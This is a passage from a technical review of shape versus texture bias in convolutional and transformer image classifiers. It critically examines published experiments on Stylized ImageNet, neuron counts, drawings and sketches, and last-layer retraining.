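The method's softmax understates this change. Inverting the formula, as before, gives the SIN network an average correlation of about 0.34 across shape pairs, up from −0.06, and 0.23 across texture pairs, down from 0.62. If the effects of shape and texture simply add up, shape explains about 40% of an average neuron's variance, up from about 10%, and texture explains 23%, down from 62%.

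Some of that rise would happen even if the network learned nothing new about shape. If SIN training had only damped the response to texture, shape would explain about 20% of the smaller total, and the shape share would be about 22.5%. The published share is 26.2%, so the rest of the network's activity must have changed as well.

The lack of change in the early stages is less certain. Islam and colleagues probably used the SIN weights that the Tübingen group had released, in which case the early layers started as ImageNet layers and may have stayed close to that starting point. The counts are also coarse, since stage 1 has 64 feature maps and its shares can only move in steps of 1.6 points. Islam and colleagues also trained both kinds of ResNet-50 from scratch to follow the counts over time, and the shape share in stage 5 again grew faster and further on SIN. However, they don't report the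 first three stages of those networks.

In AlexNet the difference begins earlier. Up to the second convolutional layer, the shape shares of the two networks are within half a point of each other. Then they separate:

| Layer | Shape, ImageNet | Shape, SIN | Texture, ImageNet | Texture, SIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 20.7% | 21.1% | 27.2% | 27.7% |
| conv3 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| pool3 | 21.7% | 25.4% | 23.8% | 20.9% |
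| fc6 | 18.8% | 24.5% | 28.7% | 21.9% |
| fc7 | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.6% | 21.5% |

The last two rows qualify the claim that AlexNet's classification layers "remove" shape. In the ImageNet network, the shape share falls after pool3, but in the SIN network it dips slightly at fc6 and is highest at fc7. The fall therefore depends on what the network learned to classify, not on the architecture alone.

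The original paper's comparison of architectures contains two errors. It lists shares of 14.1% and 40.2% for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, but these are the values for stage 2, not the last stage. The row for VGG-16 gives 15.3% and 37.9%, which are ResNet-50's values for stage 4. The paper's text counts 710 shape neurons and 1,321 texture neurons in VGG-16, or 17.3% and 32.3% of its 4,096 neurons. Both errors exaggerate the effect of SIN training.

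### More texture detectors in a shape-biased network

Chen and colleagues counted neurons with another method, Network Dissection, and got a result that seems to contradict this one. The method compares the places where a feature map is active with regions that people have marked in photographs, then labels the map with the best-matching of about 1,400 concepts, from colours and textures to whole objects. By this method, the SIN-trained ResNet-50 has more texture and colour detectors than the ordinary one, and fewer detectors of objects and their parts.

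The two methods define texture neurons differently. Islam and colleagues measure how similar a neuron's responses are when two different objects share a texture. Network Dissection measures whether a map is active on surfaces with a given texture, such as striped or spiralled ones, and such a map can also help to recognise a shape. For example, Chen and colleagues found a channel in an ordinary AlexNet that was labelled "spiralled" and responds to circular patterns, including wheels and clocks. When they set this channel to zero, the network's classification changed on 18 cue-conflict images that it had classified by shape and 22 that it had classified by texture.

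They saw the same shift towards simple detectors in networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network. These networks had an average shape bias of 67%. So a shape-biased network may recognise shapes by combining many simple pattern detectors, without needing neurons for whole objects. Islam and colleagues had cited Network Dissection to support their own counts, because both methods find more texture neurons in BagNets than in ordinary ResNets, but the two methods evidently don't agree on SIN networks.

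### Object outlines in ordinary and stylized photographs

Islam and colleagues found that a read-out module recovered better outlines from the SIN network only on stylized photographs, although one might expect the same on ordinary photographs if SIN training makes shape more prominent. The scores below are mean IoU for ResNet-50, and those for ordinary photographs come from three-layer modules. The third network was trained on SIN and ImageNet together, then on ImageNet alone.

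| Training | Ordinary, binary | Ordinary, semantic | Stylized, binary | Stylized, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| SIN | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

All the modules learned from ordinary photographs, so the ImageNet network's low scores on stylized ones partly reflect its module's reliance on texture. The SIN network's features respond less to texture, so they change less when a photograph is stylized, and its module's weights remain useful. The stylized scores therefore measure how well a module still works after the texture changes. Finding out which network holds more information about outlines in stylized photographs would require training new modules on such photographs for both networks.

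AdaIN itself may also account for some of the SIN network's advantage. Islam and colleagues used it to stylize their test photographs, and the SIN network had trained on more than a million AdaIN images. The ImageNet network had trained on none, so the method's artefacts, as well as the missing textures, may have disrupted its features.

On ordinary photographs, the SIN network loses 3.4 points on binary masks but 7.9 on semantic ones. Islam and colleagues inferred that the network knows the boundary of the object but has difficulty assigning the right category to its pixels. The untrained baselines of 58.0 and 6.0 suggest otherwise. Measured from there, the SIN network achieves

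(76.4 − 58.0) / (79.8 − 58.0) = 84%

of the ImageNet network's gain on binary masks, and

(53.7 − 6.0) / (61.6 − 6.0) = 86%

of its gain on semantic masks. The semantic loss is larger in points only because ImageNet training adds so much more to the semantic score in the first place.

Islam and colleagues also show a stylized bird that the SIN network classifies correctly, although a one-layer module recovers only part of its silhouette. A network with a high shape bias doesn't necessarily make a complete outline available. It may need only a few distinctive contours, such as a beak and a wing, to classify an object.

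### Keeping and removing neurons

Islam and colleagues then asked which neurons the read-out modules depend on. They ranked the neurons in the last stage by how much information they share across shape pairs, and again across texture pairs. In one experiment, they trained new modules on only the top few percent of neurons from one ranking or the other. The texture neurons gave better masks than the shape neurons in the ImageNet network, while the reverse was true in the SIN network. This is reasonable evidence that SIN training moves usable information about objects into different neurons.

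In a second experiment they trained nothing new. They set the highest-ranking neurons to zero and ran the existing modules on ordinary photographs.

| Neurons removed | ImageNet, binary | ImageNet, semantic | SIN, binary | SIN, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| 100 shape | 68.8 | 46.4 | 64.6 | 37.1 |
| 100 texture | 69.3 | 44.7 | 65.7 | 39.2 |
| 100 residual | 68.3 | 46.7 | 64.7 | 37.3 |
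| 300 shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| 300 texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| 300 residual | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

They concluded that the SIN network relies more on its shape neurons than the ImageNet network does, but the first row makes that comparison doubtful. The ImageNet scores of 70.6 and 50.9 are the one-layer module's, while the SIN scores of 76.4 and 53.7 are the three-layer module's. If the two networks had different modules, the drops aren't comparable, since a deeper module may react more strongly to missing inputs. If both had one-layer modules, the SIN baseline is wrong and the true drop is unknown.

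Either problem would explain the odd result that removing 100 of the SIN network's 2,048 neurons lowers its score on binary masks by about 11 or 12 points, whichever kind of neuron is removed.

Islam and colleagues also compare the drop between 100 and 300 removed neurons, which avoids the first row. Over that range, removing shape neurons lowers the semantic score by 11.3 points for the SIN network and 8.4 for the ImageNet network. But removing texture neurons from the SIN network also lowers it by 11.3 points. On binary masks, the results are the reverse of what they predicted. Removing 300 texture neurons hurts the SIN network's score more than removing 300 shape neurons, while the opposite is true for the ImageNet network.

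The removal experiment therefore doesn't show that the SIN network depends especially on shape neurons. It also tests the modules rather than the network's own classifications. Chen and colleagues did test classifications in their single-channel experiment, but only on ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

To combine the benefits of both image sets, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on SIN and ImageNet together for 45 epochs, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet alone for another 60. The resulting network, Shape-ResNet, is slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary network (76.7% against 76.1%). It is considerably better as the basis of an object detector, with a mean average precision of 75.1 against 70.7.

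Despite its name, Shape-ResNet has a shape bias of only 20.5%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning a SIN network on ImageNet brought back a texture bias of 79.7%, along with fewer texture detectors and more object detectors. This may not be independent confirmation, because their SIN network came from the Tübingen group's release and the fine-tuned one may have too. The network evidently returns to classifying by texture once the training photographs contain useful textures again.

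Fine-tuning doesn't fully return the features to those of an ordinary network. Islam and colleagues counted 376 shape neurons in the last stage of the fine-tuned network, compared with 349 in the ordinary one and 536 in the SIN network. The difference of 27 could be chance, since they don't report how much the counts vary between training runs. In stage 4, however, shape neurons make up 17.7% of the fine-tuned network's neurons, the same share as in the SIN network, compared with 15.3% in the ordinary network. Two networks with the same shape bias can therefore differ internally. This difference doesn't help a read-out module cope with new textures, though. The fine-tuned network's scores on stylized photographs are about as low as the ordinary network's.

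Geirhos and colleagues attributed the better object detection to a more shape-based representation. Shape-ResNet no longer prefers shape in its decisions, so that preference can't explain the improvement. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) suggests another explanation for a related benefit, greater robustness to noise and blur. Stylization may help simply as data augmentation (extra training on altered copies of the images), with shape bias as a by-product. Pre-training on edge maps also raised shape bias but didn't consistently improve robustness, which supports this explanation.

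How far the texture bias returns may depend on the data. *Shape Prior is Not All You Need* (Chung, 2022) reports that fine-tuned networks are biased towards texture to different degrees on different datasets. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports an apparent counterexample, in which a shape bias did not fade when a network was fine-tuned on ordinary images only. But that study tested for shape bias with negative images, in which light and dark are reversed. A negative keeps much of an object's texture, so a network can learn to recognize negatives without relying less on texture.

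### Training on shape and texture together

A network can also learn more about shape without unlearning texture. In *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, stylizing a random 10% of the images. On their own cue-conflict images, shape accuracy increased and texture accuracy hardly changed. Shape accuracy can rise without texture accuracy falling because networks normally give many cue-conflict images neither the shape label nor the texture label.

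Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, built this idea into the labels. They used AdaIN to combine pairs of ImageNet pictures, so that the texture came from another object instead of a painting. Each combined picture then received a mixture of two labels:

y = γ · y_shape + (1 − γ) · y_texture

With their setting of γ = 0.8, the target for a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon is 80% "chimpanzee" and 20% "lemon". For comparison, they trained networks on such pictures with only the shape label or only the texture label. The training data for all these networks also included ordinary photographs. The mixed labels raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9%, while the shape labels alone lowered it to 76.2%.

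Li and colleagues then replaced the final layer, froze the rest of the network, and trained the new layer to classify textures or materials, which amounts to a linear probe for texture. To test shape, they instead measured the networks' own accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects.

| Labels on combined pictures | Sketches | Kylberg textures | Flickr materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 23.8% | 99.5% | 74.6% |
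| Shape | 27.9% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Texture | 24.3% | 99.6% | 79.2% |
| Both | 28.4% | 99.5% | 75.8% |

The Kylberg textures are too easy to be very informative. On the materials, the network with shape labels scores only 1.3 points below the ordinary one, even though texture did not help it predict the labels of its combined pictures. It also trained on ordinary photographs, where texture was useful, so a network trained on SIN alone might lose more.

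Tripathi and colleagues later applied the methods of Islam and colleagues to the networks trained with mixed labels. In ResNet-50, the share of shape neurons rose from 17.0% to 18.5%, and the share of texture neurons fell from 33.8% to 28.5%. The shape bias rose only from 19.8% to 23.1%. Yet three-layer modules recovered slightly worse binary masks from this network than from the ordinary one, with a score of 78.9 instead of 79.8. The deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 also gained shape neurons and lost about half a point on binary masks, but their semantic scores improved by more than a point.

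Tripathi and colleagues' own method laid an edge map of one picture over the shuffled pieces of another and gave the result the edge map's label. It produced still more shape neurons (19.5% in ResNet-50) and a binary score of 79.2. The outlines probably have little room to improve, since even a ResNet-50 trained end to end for segmentation scores only 82.2.

No published study appears to have run Hermann and colleagues' GST probes on any layer of a SIN network. The texture probe would be the more informative of the two, because it could show whether the network has lost texture information or merely stopped using it to classify. Several results favour the second possibility. Texture still explains roughly a fifth of the variance in the SIN network's last stage, and materials remained almost as decodable after Li and colleagues' training with shape labels. Hermann and Lampinen found that features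 irrelevant to a network's training labels remained decodable above chance.

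## Drawings and sketches in the layers of VGG-16

Cue-conflict images give an object a misleading texture, while line drawings remove its natural texture. In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) used drawings to study VGG-16, one of the four texture-biased networks in the original cue-conflict study. A professional artist drew the pictures by hand, so unlike the GST images, they don't depend on the features of an ImageNet-trained network.

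### The pictures and the answers

The set covers 42 kinds of object, half of them natural and half man-made, with one photograph, one drawing and one sketch of each. The photographs show the object without its background. The drawings follow the contours in the photographs closely but differ greatly from them in colour and texture. The sketches leave out more detail and distort some contours and sizes.

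Singer and colleagues counted VGG-16's top label as correct if it named the object or a subtype, such as any dog breed for "dog". They also asked 480 people online to name the pictures in one word. The last two rows of the table report later experiments with the same architecture.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 79% | 14% | 2% |
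| VGG-16, trained on SIN | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

The ImageNet-trained network thus recognised 6 of the 42 drawings and one sketch, while people named the drawings about as well as the photographs.

The network may still be able to use shape. Most of its training photographs contain nothing like thin lines on an empty background, so it may fail for reasons other than the missing texture. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested three similar networks on coloured drawings of 61 common objects, and the networks classified 80% to 90% of them correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for greyscale versions and by another 30, to roughly 40%, for silhouettes, which show only an object's outline.

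### Representational similarity analysis

Singer and colleagues applied representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, to seven layers of VGG-16. These were the five pooling layers (pool1 to pool5), which each follow a block of convolutional layers, and the first two of the three fully connected layers.

For each layer, they recorded the activation vector h_i for each of the 42 photographs and computed a dissimilarity for every pair:

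d_ij = 1 − r(h_i, h_j)

Here r is the correlation between the two vectors across the layer's units. The result is a 42 × 42 table with 861 different pairs. They made a second table from the drawings in the same way, then computed the rank correlation between the two lists of 861 numbers. The rank correlation is high if, for instance, a dog and a horse are close together and both far from a hammer in both the photographs and the drawings. This procedure never compares a photograph directly with a drawing.

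Unlike a linear probe, RSA learns no weights, so the result mostly reflects whatever dominates the activity, as in the nearest-neighbour comparisons of GST images. Kubilius and colleagues illustrate the difference with GaborJet, a simple model that applies a single layer of filters. A classifier could learn to sort GaborJet's outputs for nine test shapes into spiky, smooth and cubic, but the distances between those outputs don't match the similarities people see.

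The two methods are nonetheless related. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out the connection for linear CKA, a close relative of RSA. Let X hold a layer's activations for M objects shown as photographs, one row per object, and let Y hold those for the drawings, with the mean of each column subtracted. Let z be any assignment of numbers to the objects. A linear read-out of z from X, with a penalty on large weights, has the output K_X z, where K_X = XXᵀ/M is a table of pairwise similarities. The read-out from Y has the output K_Y z. If the entries of z are random, uncorrelated and of unit variance, the average agreement between the two outputs is

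E[zᵀ K_X K_Y z] = Tr(K_X K_Y) = Σ_ij (K_X)_ij (K_Y)_ij

The right-hand side multiplies the two similarity tables entry by entry, and linear CKA then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Comparing the tables therefore measures how well linear read-outs agree on average over all possible labellings, whereas a shape probe tests only one. A particular labelling can remain easy to decode from both kinds of picture even when similarity falls.

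The choice of similarity measure also matters. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats the link to linear read-outs as established for RSA too, but notes that common measures often disagree.

### Where drawings and photographs diverge

In raw pixels, the similarity tables for photographs and drawings have little in common. In the ImageNet-trained VGG-16, the correlation between these tables rises from pool1 to pool4 and then drops sharply towards the second fully connected layer. The correlation between photographs and sketches follows the same course but is lower throughout, and it is close to zero by that layer. Drawings and sketches remain similar to each other to the end, and from pool3 onwards they increasingly form a cluster separate from the photographs.

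Singer and colleagues repeated the analysis on a VGG-16 with random weights. The correlations again rose up to pool4, so much of the rise comes from the architecture. Training significantly raised the correlation between photographs and drawings only at pool2 and pool3. In the untrained network the correlations did not drop after pool4, and from pool5 onwards photographs and drawings were more strongly correlated than in the trained network, so the late divergence results from training.

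This is better evidence of a learned change than the fall in AlexNet's shape decodability, because Hermann and Lampinen found a similar fall in an untrained AlexNet. The two untrained results are compatible, because random layers can make individual objects harder for a probe to tell apart while processing photographs and drawings in much the same way.

The fully connected layers can't be the only cause of the drop in similarity, since the similarity is already lower at pool5. A network with only convolutional layers also showed a drop in its later layers, though a weaker one.

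An earlier study, *Common Object Representations for Visual Production and Recognition* (Fan, Yamins and Turk-Browne, 2018), found no such drop. It compared drawings and photographs of 105 kinds of object in a different convolutional network, also trained only on photographs. The correlation between the two tables rose from 0.144 in the bottom layer to 0.547 in the top one. Fan and colleagues averaged the activations over about 80 drawings and over 200 photographs per category, which cancels out many peculiarities of individual pictures, while Singer and colleagues had one picture of each type. The networks also differ in design, so it is hard to tell which difference matters more.

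Fan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict each drawing's category. On held-out drawings, accuracy rose from 18.6% in the bottom layer to 64.8% in the top layer, against a chance level of just under 1%. A network trained only on photographs can thus make a drawing's category easy to decode.

### What remains in the late layers

Category information survives the late divergence in VGG-16, even though drawings cluster together. Singer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate natural from man-made objects on 36 of the 42 pictures of one type, tested it on the other six, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits. The classifier performed above chance from pool3 onwards for photographs, from pool4 for drawings and from pool2 for sketches.

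When Singer and colleagues trained the classifier on photographs and tested it on drawings or sketches, it did no better than chance in any layer. When they trained it on drawings and tested it on sketches, it performed above chance. They concluded that the representations of drawings are shifted away from those of photographs but not destroyed. VGG-16's final layer also learned only from photographs, which would explain how it can misclassify drawings whose category is still decodable.

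The transfer failed even at pool4, where the similarity tables agree best. These results are compatible because the tables don't record which units carry a pattern. If drawings produced the same patterns as photographs but with the units shuffled, the two tables would be identical, yet a classifier trained on photographs would be useless for drawings. Noise may also have contributed to the failure, since pool4 has about 100,000 activations and the classifier had only 36 training pictures.

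Separating natural from man-made objects is also a coarse test. Man-made objects tend to have straighter edges, so a classifier could succeed without representing whole objects. Classification succeeded one layer earlier for sketches than for photographs, which fits this explanation.

The comparison with human judgments is more informative. Singer and colleagues showed 742 people three objects at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and built a table of perceived similarities from the answers. For drawings, the network's similarities correlated significantly with the human ones from pool3 onwards. The correlation rose until pool5 and then held steady through the fully connected layers, but it was always lower than for photographs. The drawings have no natural texture, so the match must come from the lines. People may have judged partly by where objects usually occur, which would limit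 how closely any network could match them.

### A shape-biased network and a fine-tuned one

If texture bias causes the late divergence, the divergence should be smaller in a VGG-16 trained on SIN. Singer and colleagues found that this network's representations of photographs and drawings were more alike from pool4 onwards than the original network's, while the earlier layers differed little between the two networks. This agrees with the neuron counts of Islam and colleagues, in which SIN training mainly changed the later layers. The SIN-trained network recognised 21 drawings, compared with 6 for the original. It also recognised 6 sketches instead of 1, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

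Texture bias is probably only part of the explanation, since the SIN network still misclassified half the drawings. SIN also varies colour and contrast, which could help the network classify drawings even if its use of shape stayed the same.

In the last experiment, Singer and colleagues froze the ImageNet-trained network up to pool4 and retrained all the later layers on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 51,000 drawings of ImageNet's categories. The fine-tuned network recognised 33 of the 42 drawings, and its representations of photographs and drawings became more similar in the retrained layers. They concluded that the features up to pool4 are general enough to support recognising drawings.

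The result shows that pool4 retains the necessary information, but not that this information is easy to decode. The three convolutional and three fully connected layers that were retrained contain about 131 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights, which makes them a far more powerful decoder than a linear probe. Repeating the fine-tuning on top of frozen layers with random weights would show how much of the success depends on features learned from ImageNet.

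### Outline or category

The late layers could retain a drawing's outline, or only the category that the network has inferred from it. Ordinary pictures can't show which, because objects of the same category tend to have similar shapes. In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used two sets of greyscale pictures designed to separate shape from category. The larger set has 54 pictures in six categories, such as minerals, musical instruments and tools, and each category contains the same nine types of shape. People arranged the pictures once by shape and once by category, and the two resulting tables were practically uncorrelated (0.006).

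Zeman and colleagues then correlated each table with the layers of four ImageNet-trained networks. Shape was present from the first layer, grew stronger and then fell in the last layers to about its initial level. Category barely registered until the last few layers and peaked in the last fully connected layer, which outputs the class scores. The correlations in that layer were:

| Network | Shape | Category |
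|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet) | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

This matters for the GST probes because the label "cat" refers to both an outline and a category. Early layers contain little category information, so a shape probe there has to rely on contours. In a late layer, it could also rely on units that respond to cats of any outline. The fall in AlexNet's shape decodability in late layers could therefore be the net effect of a larger loss of outline information, partly offset by a gain in category information.

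The texture labels are ambiguous in the same way, since "elephant" can mean the skin or the animal. Texture may become easier to decode in AlexNet's last layers partly because the network has begun to classify these pictures as elephants. Probing for the outline alone would require pictures like those of Zeman and colleagues, in which knowing the category doesn't reveal the shape.

Even then, the separation would be incomplete. Kubilius and colleagues had used the same 54 pictures with three of these networks, and the correlations with category were about as high for silhouettes as for the original pictures. Networks can evidently infer some category information from the outline.

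How much shape the late layers lose also depends on how shape is defined. In Zeman and colleagues' smaller set, where the shapes are either elongated or compact, the correlation with shape was still between 0.29 and 0.60 in the last layer. Kubilius and colleagues found that similarity in overall physical form dropped abruptly in the upper layers, while perceived similarity, such as between two spiky shapes, tended to increase.

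In *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018) showed AlexNet and two VGG networks 64 abstract shapes without texture. They compared the networks' responses with other researchers' recordings of 119 neurons responding to the same shapes in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The match with the neurons peaked in the deep convolutional layers and then declined. The peak correlation was about 0.6, compared with about 0.4 in untrained networks, so ImageNet training changes how these layers represent shape, not just texture. Human similarity judgments matched the last layers best, particularly in their sensitivity to whether edges are straight or curved.

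### Drawings in newer networks

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained linear probes throughout 15 such models. In the large versions of DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, the best accuracy on a set of sketches came from inside the final block of layers, so there was no late loss to speak of. On Quickdraw, a set of cruder drawings, intermediate layers did better. For DINOv3, accuracy was 61% at the final block's output and 68% at the best place in the network. (Odonnat and colleagues chose that place by its test accuracy, which makes the difference slightly too large.)

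Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) tested recent networks without training a probe in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* They took photographs, line drawings and minimal geometric drawings of 24 items and ranked the pictures in one format by their distance from a picture in another. A perfect network would always rank the matching item first, and guessing would give an average rank of 12.5. The best network, a version of DINOv3, averaged 2.2. The last layer gave the best result in only 49% of the networks. Networks trained to classify images did worse than those trained without labels or on image-text pairs, although the classifiers had also tended to learn from fewer images.

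## Retraining the final layer on frozen features

Singer and colleagues got VGG-16 to recognise most drawings by retraining every layer after pool4, about 131 million weights. Retraining only the final layer is a stricter test of frozen features, because that layer is linear and can compute only what a linear probe can. If a probe can identify the cat's shape in an image of a cat with elephant skin, a new final layer on the same features should be able to classify the image as a cat.

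### Why training favours the stronger cue

Take a final layer that separates two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, using one shape feature and one texture feature. On ordinary photographs both agree with the label, but the texture signal is three times as strong:

x = (1·y, 3·y)

The layer computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers with its sign. Many different weights classify every photograph correctly, and weight decay favours small ones. Suppose training finds the smallest weights that give every photograph a score of at least 1 on the correct side (a margin of 1). This requires w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest vector that satisfies it is

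w = (0.1, 0.3)

Weights that use shape alone, (1, 0), classify the photographs equally well but have ten times the squared length. The result doesn't depend on weight decay. If the weights start at zero, every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 3), so they stay in the ratio 1 to 3.

A cue-conflict image with the shape of class +1 and the texture of class −1 has the features (1, −3). Its score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the layer classifies it by texture. Texture contributes nine times as much to the score as shape, although its feature is only three times as large, because the larger feature also gets the larger weight. A probe is trained on cue-conflict images in which texture agrees with the shape label only half the time. The smallest weights that fit these images are (1, 0), which recover the shape perfectly.

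The example assumes that evidence from the two cues is additive. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found this approximately true of a network that tells landbirds from waterbirds. The network's scores for a bird on a background were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

### Birds on the wrong background

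Kirichenko and colleagues studied whether a network that relies on a misleading cue still learns the proper one. In their bird dataset, about 95% of the training pictures show a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. They trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures, starting from ImageNet weights. Its accuracy was 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

They then froze the network and fitted a new final layer to about 500 pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a leading method that trains the whole network to do well on every group. When the original training set contained no mismatched pictures, a new final layer still raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%.

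Much of what the new layer used may have come from ImageNet, since features from a network that had never trained on the bird dataset also did fairly well. A second experiment avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch. The top half of each picture showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. The bottom half defined the label, but during training the digit always agreed with it. The networks scored 0% on pictures where the digit disagreed with the label, yet a linear classifier on their last convolutional features could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. It did not reach high accuracy on photographs of cars and trucks, the hardest of the three kinds of image used in the bottom half. This exception fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that an easy feature can suppress a hard one.

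### Refitting ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet

In their texture-bias experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues used a standard ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. They stored its 2,048 post-pool features for every SIN training image, rescaled each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and trained a new final layer of about two million weights to predict ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They repeated this with SIN and ImageNet combined. The table compares the new layers with networks in which all weights were trained.

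| Weights trained | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Final layer only | ImageNet and SIN | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Final layer only | SIN | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| All | ImageNet and SIN | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| All | SIN | 81.4% | 60.3% |

The final layer evidently sets part of the bias, since the first three rows share the same features. On the combined images, replacing it achieves

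(30.6 − 21.4) / (34.7 − 21.4) = 69%

of the increase that full training achieves. On SIN alone, it achieves only

(34.0 − 21.4) / (81.4 − 21.4) = 21%

Most of the effect of full SIN training must therefore come from changes to the features, either alone or together with the final layer. This agrees with Islam and colleagues' neuron counts, which differ most between the two networks in the last stage.

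Kirichenko and colleagues emphasise the role of the final layer, although they recommend full training for the highest shape bias. They also discuss Shape-ResNet, which transfers well to other tasks but has no higher shape bias than an ordinary network, and suggest that its features capture shape well while its final layer favours texture. That is possible, but fine-tuning on ImageNet changed all of Shape-ResNet's layers, so the earlier ones may also contribute to its low shape bias.

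Fitting a new final layer to ImageNet and SIN raised the shape bias of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from 36% to 39.9% and its ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 79.7%. The transformer had been trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection and then on ImageNet. There is no fully retrained version for comparison, so it is unclear whether ViT-B/16's features leave less room for improvement than ResNet-50's or whether full training would also have had little effect.

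The shape bias can rise even if the model gets no more shapes right. In Hermann and colleagues' random-crop ResNet-50, the shape match is 11.7% and the texture match is 48.4%. If the texture match fell to 22.7% and the shape match stayed the same, the shape bias would rise to 34%. Kirichenko and colleagues plot shape and texture decisions by category, but their table gives only the shape bias, so it doesn't show how much more often the new layers get the shape right.

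Retraining only the final layer had similarly mixed results on other tests. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's categories, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 23.8%. With the final layer fitted to both image sets, it scored 27.2%, close to the fully trained network's 27.6%. On photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the new layer gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for full training. This may be because corruption disrupts the features themselves, so new weights on those features can't help much.

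### Why the new layer stops at 34%

The frozen features probably contain enough shape information for a final layer with a strong shape bias. A shape probe on post-pool features is itself a new final layer, with 16 outputs instead of 1,000. Hermann and colleagues reached 66.2% accuracy with a probe just before ResNet-50's pool and somewhat less just after it. Any layer that gives the shape category for more than half of the images must have a shape bias above 50%, since texture answers can only come from the remaining images. However, the probe's accuracy is higher partly because its training data included the same object pictures in other textures.

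The training images may be part of the problem, because SIN doesn't remove natural texture completely. Suppose repainting leaves a fraction ε of the texture signal, so that a stylized photograph has the features (y, 3εy). The smallest weights that work now point in the direction (1, 3ε), and the score of the cue-conflict image (1, −3) is proportional to

1 − 9ε

If ε is larger than 1/9, the layer still classifies by texture, even though the shape feature is perfect. Real SIN pictures contain some local cues, as the BagNet results show. The painting also adds random variation to the texture feature, which should lower its weight, so the real threshold is probably higher than 1/9.

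Two details of the method may also have kept the shape bias down. The first is that SIN consists of repainted versions of the photographs the frozen network was trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues got a lower worst-group accuracy when they fitted the final layer to reused training pictures instead of new ones. It dropped from 92.9% to 90.2% in the bird experiments and from 88.3% to 80.7% on a dataset of faces labelled by hair colour. Repainting the photographs may or may not avoid this problem.

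The other is that the SIN layer received only about 12,000 updates, and Kirichenko and colleagues chose the batch size that gave the best accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Hermann and colleagues gave their linear classifiers on ResNet-50 features about 300,000 updates. The 34.0% is therefore better read as a lower bound on the highest shape bias these features allow.

Rescaling the features could have had its own effect, in either direction. In the two-feature example, it would turn (y, 3y) into (y, y), and a layer fitted to ordinary photographs would then weight both cues equally. Refitting the layer on ImageNet alone would measure this effect. Kirichenko and colleagues include such a refit in their plot but not in their table.

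### New final layers with ImageNet labels

Hermann and colleagues refit classifiers on frozen features using ordinary ImageNet photographs and labels. They first retrained all three fully connected layers of an AlexNet. Its shape bias hardly changed, from 30.6% to 29.9%, so retraining by itself doesn't make a network more shape-biased.

They also replaced the three fully connected layers with a single linear classifier on pool3. Its shape bias was 33.2%, with a shape match of 18.2% and a texture match of 36.5%. Although decodable shape drops after pool3, this classifier's shape match was only 0.7 points higher than with the retrained fully connected layers. This is evidence against blaming those layers for the network's texture bias.

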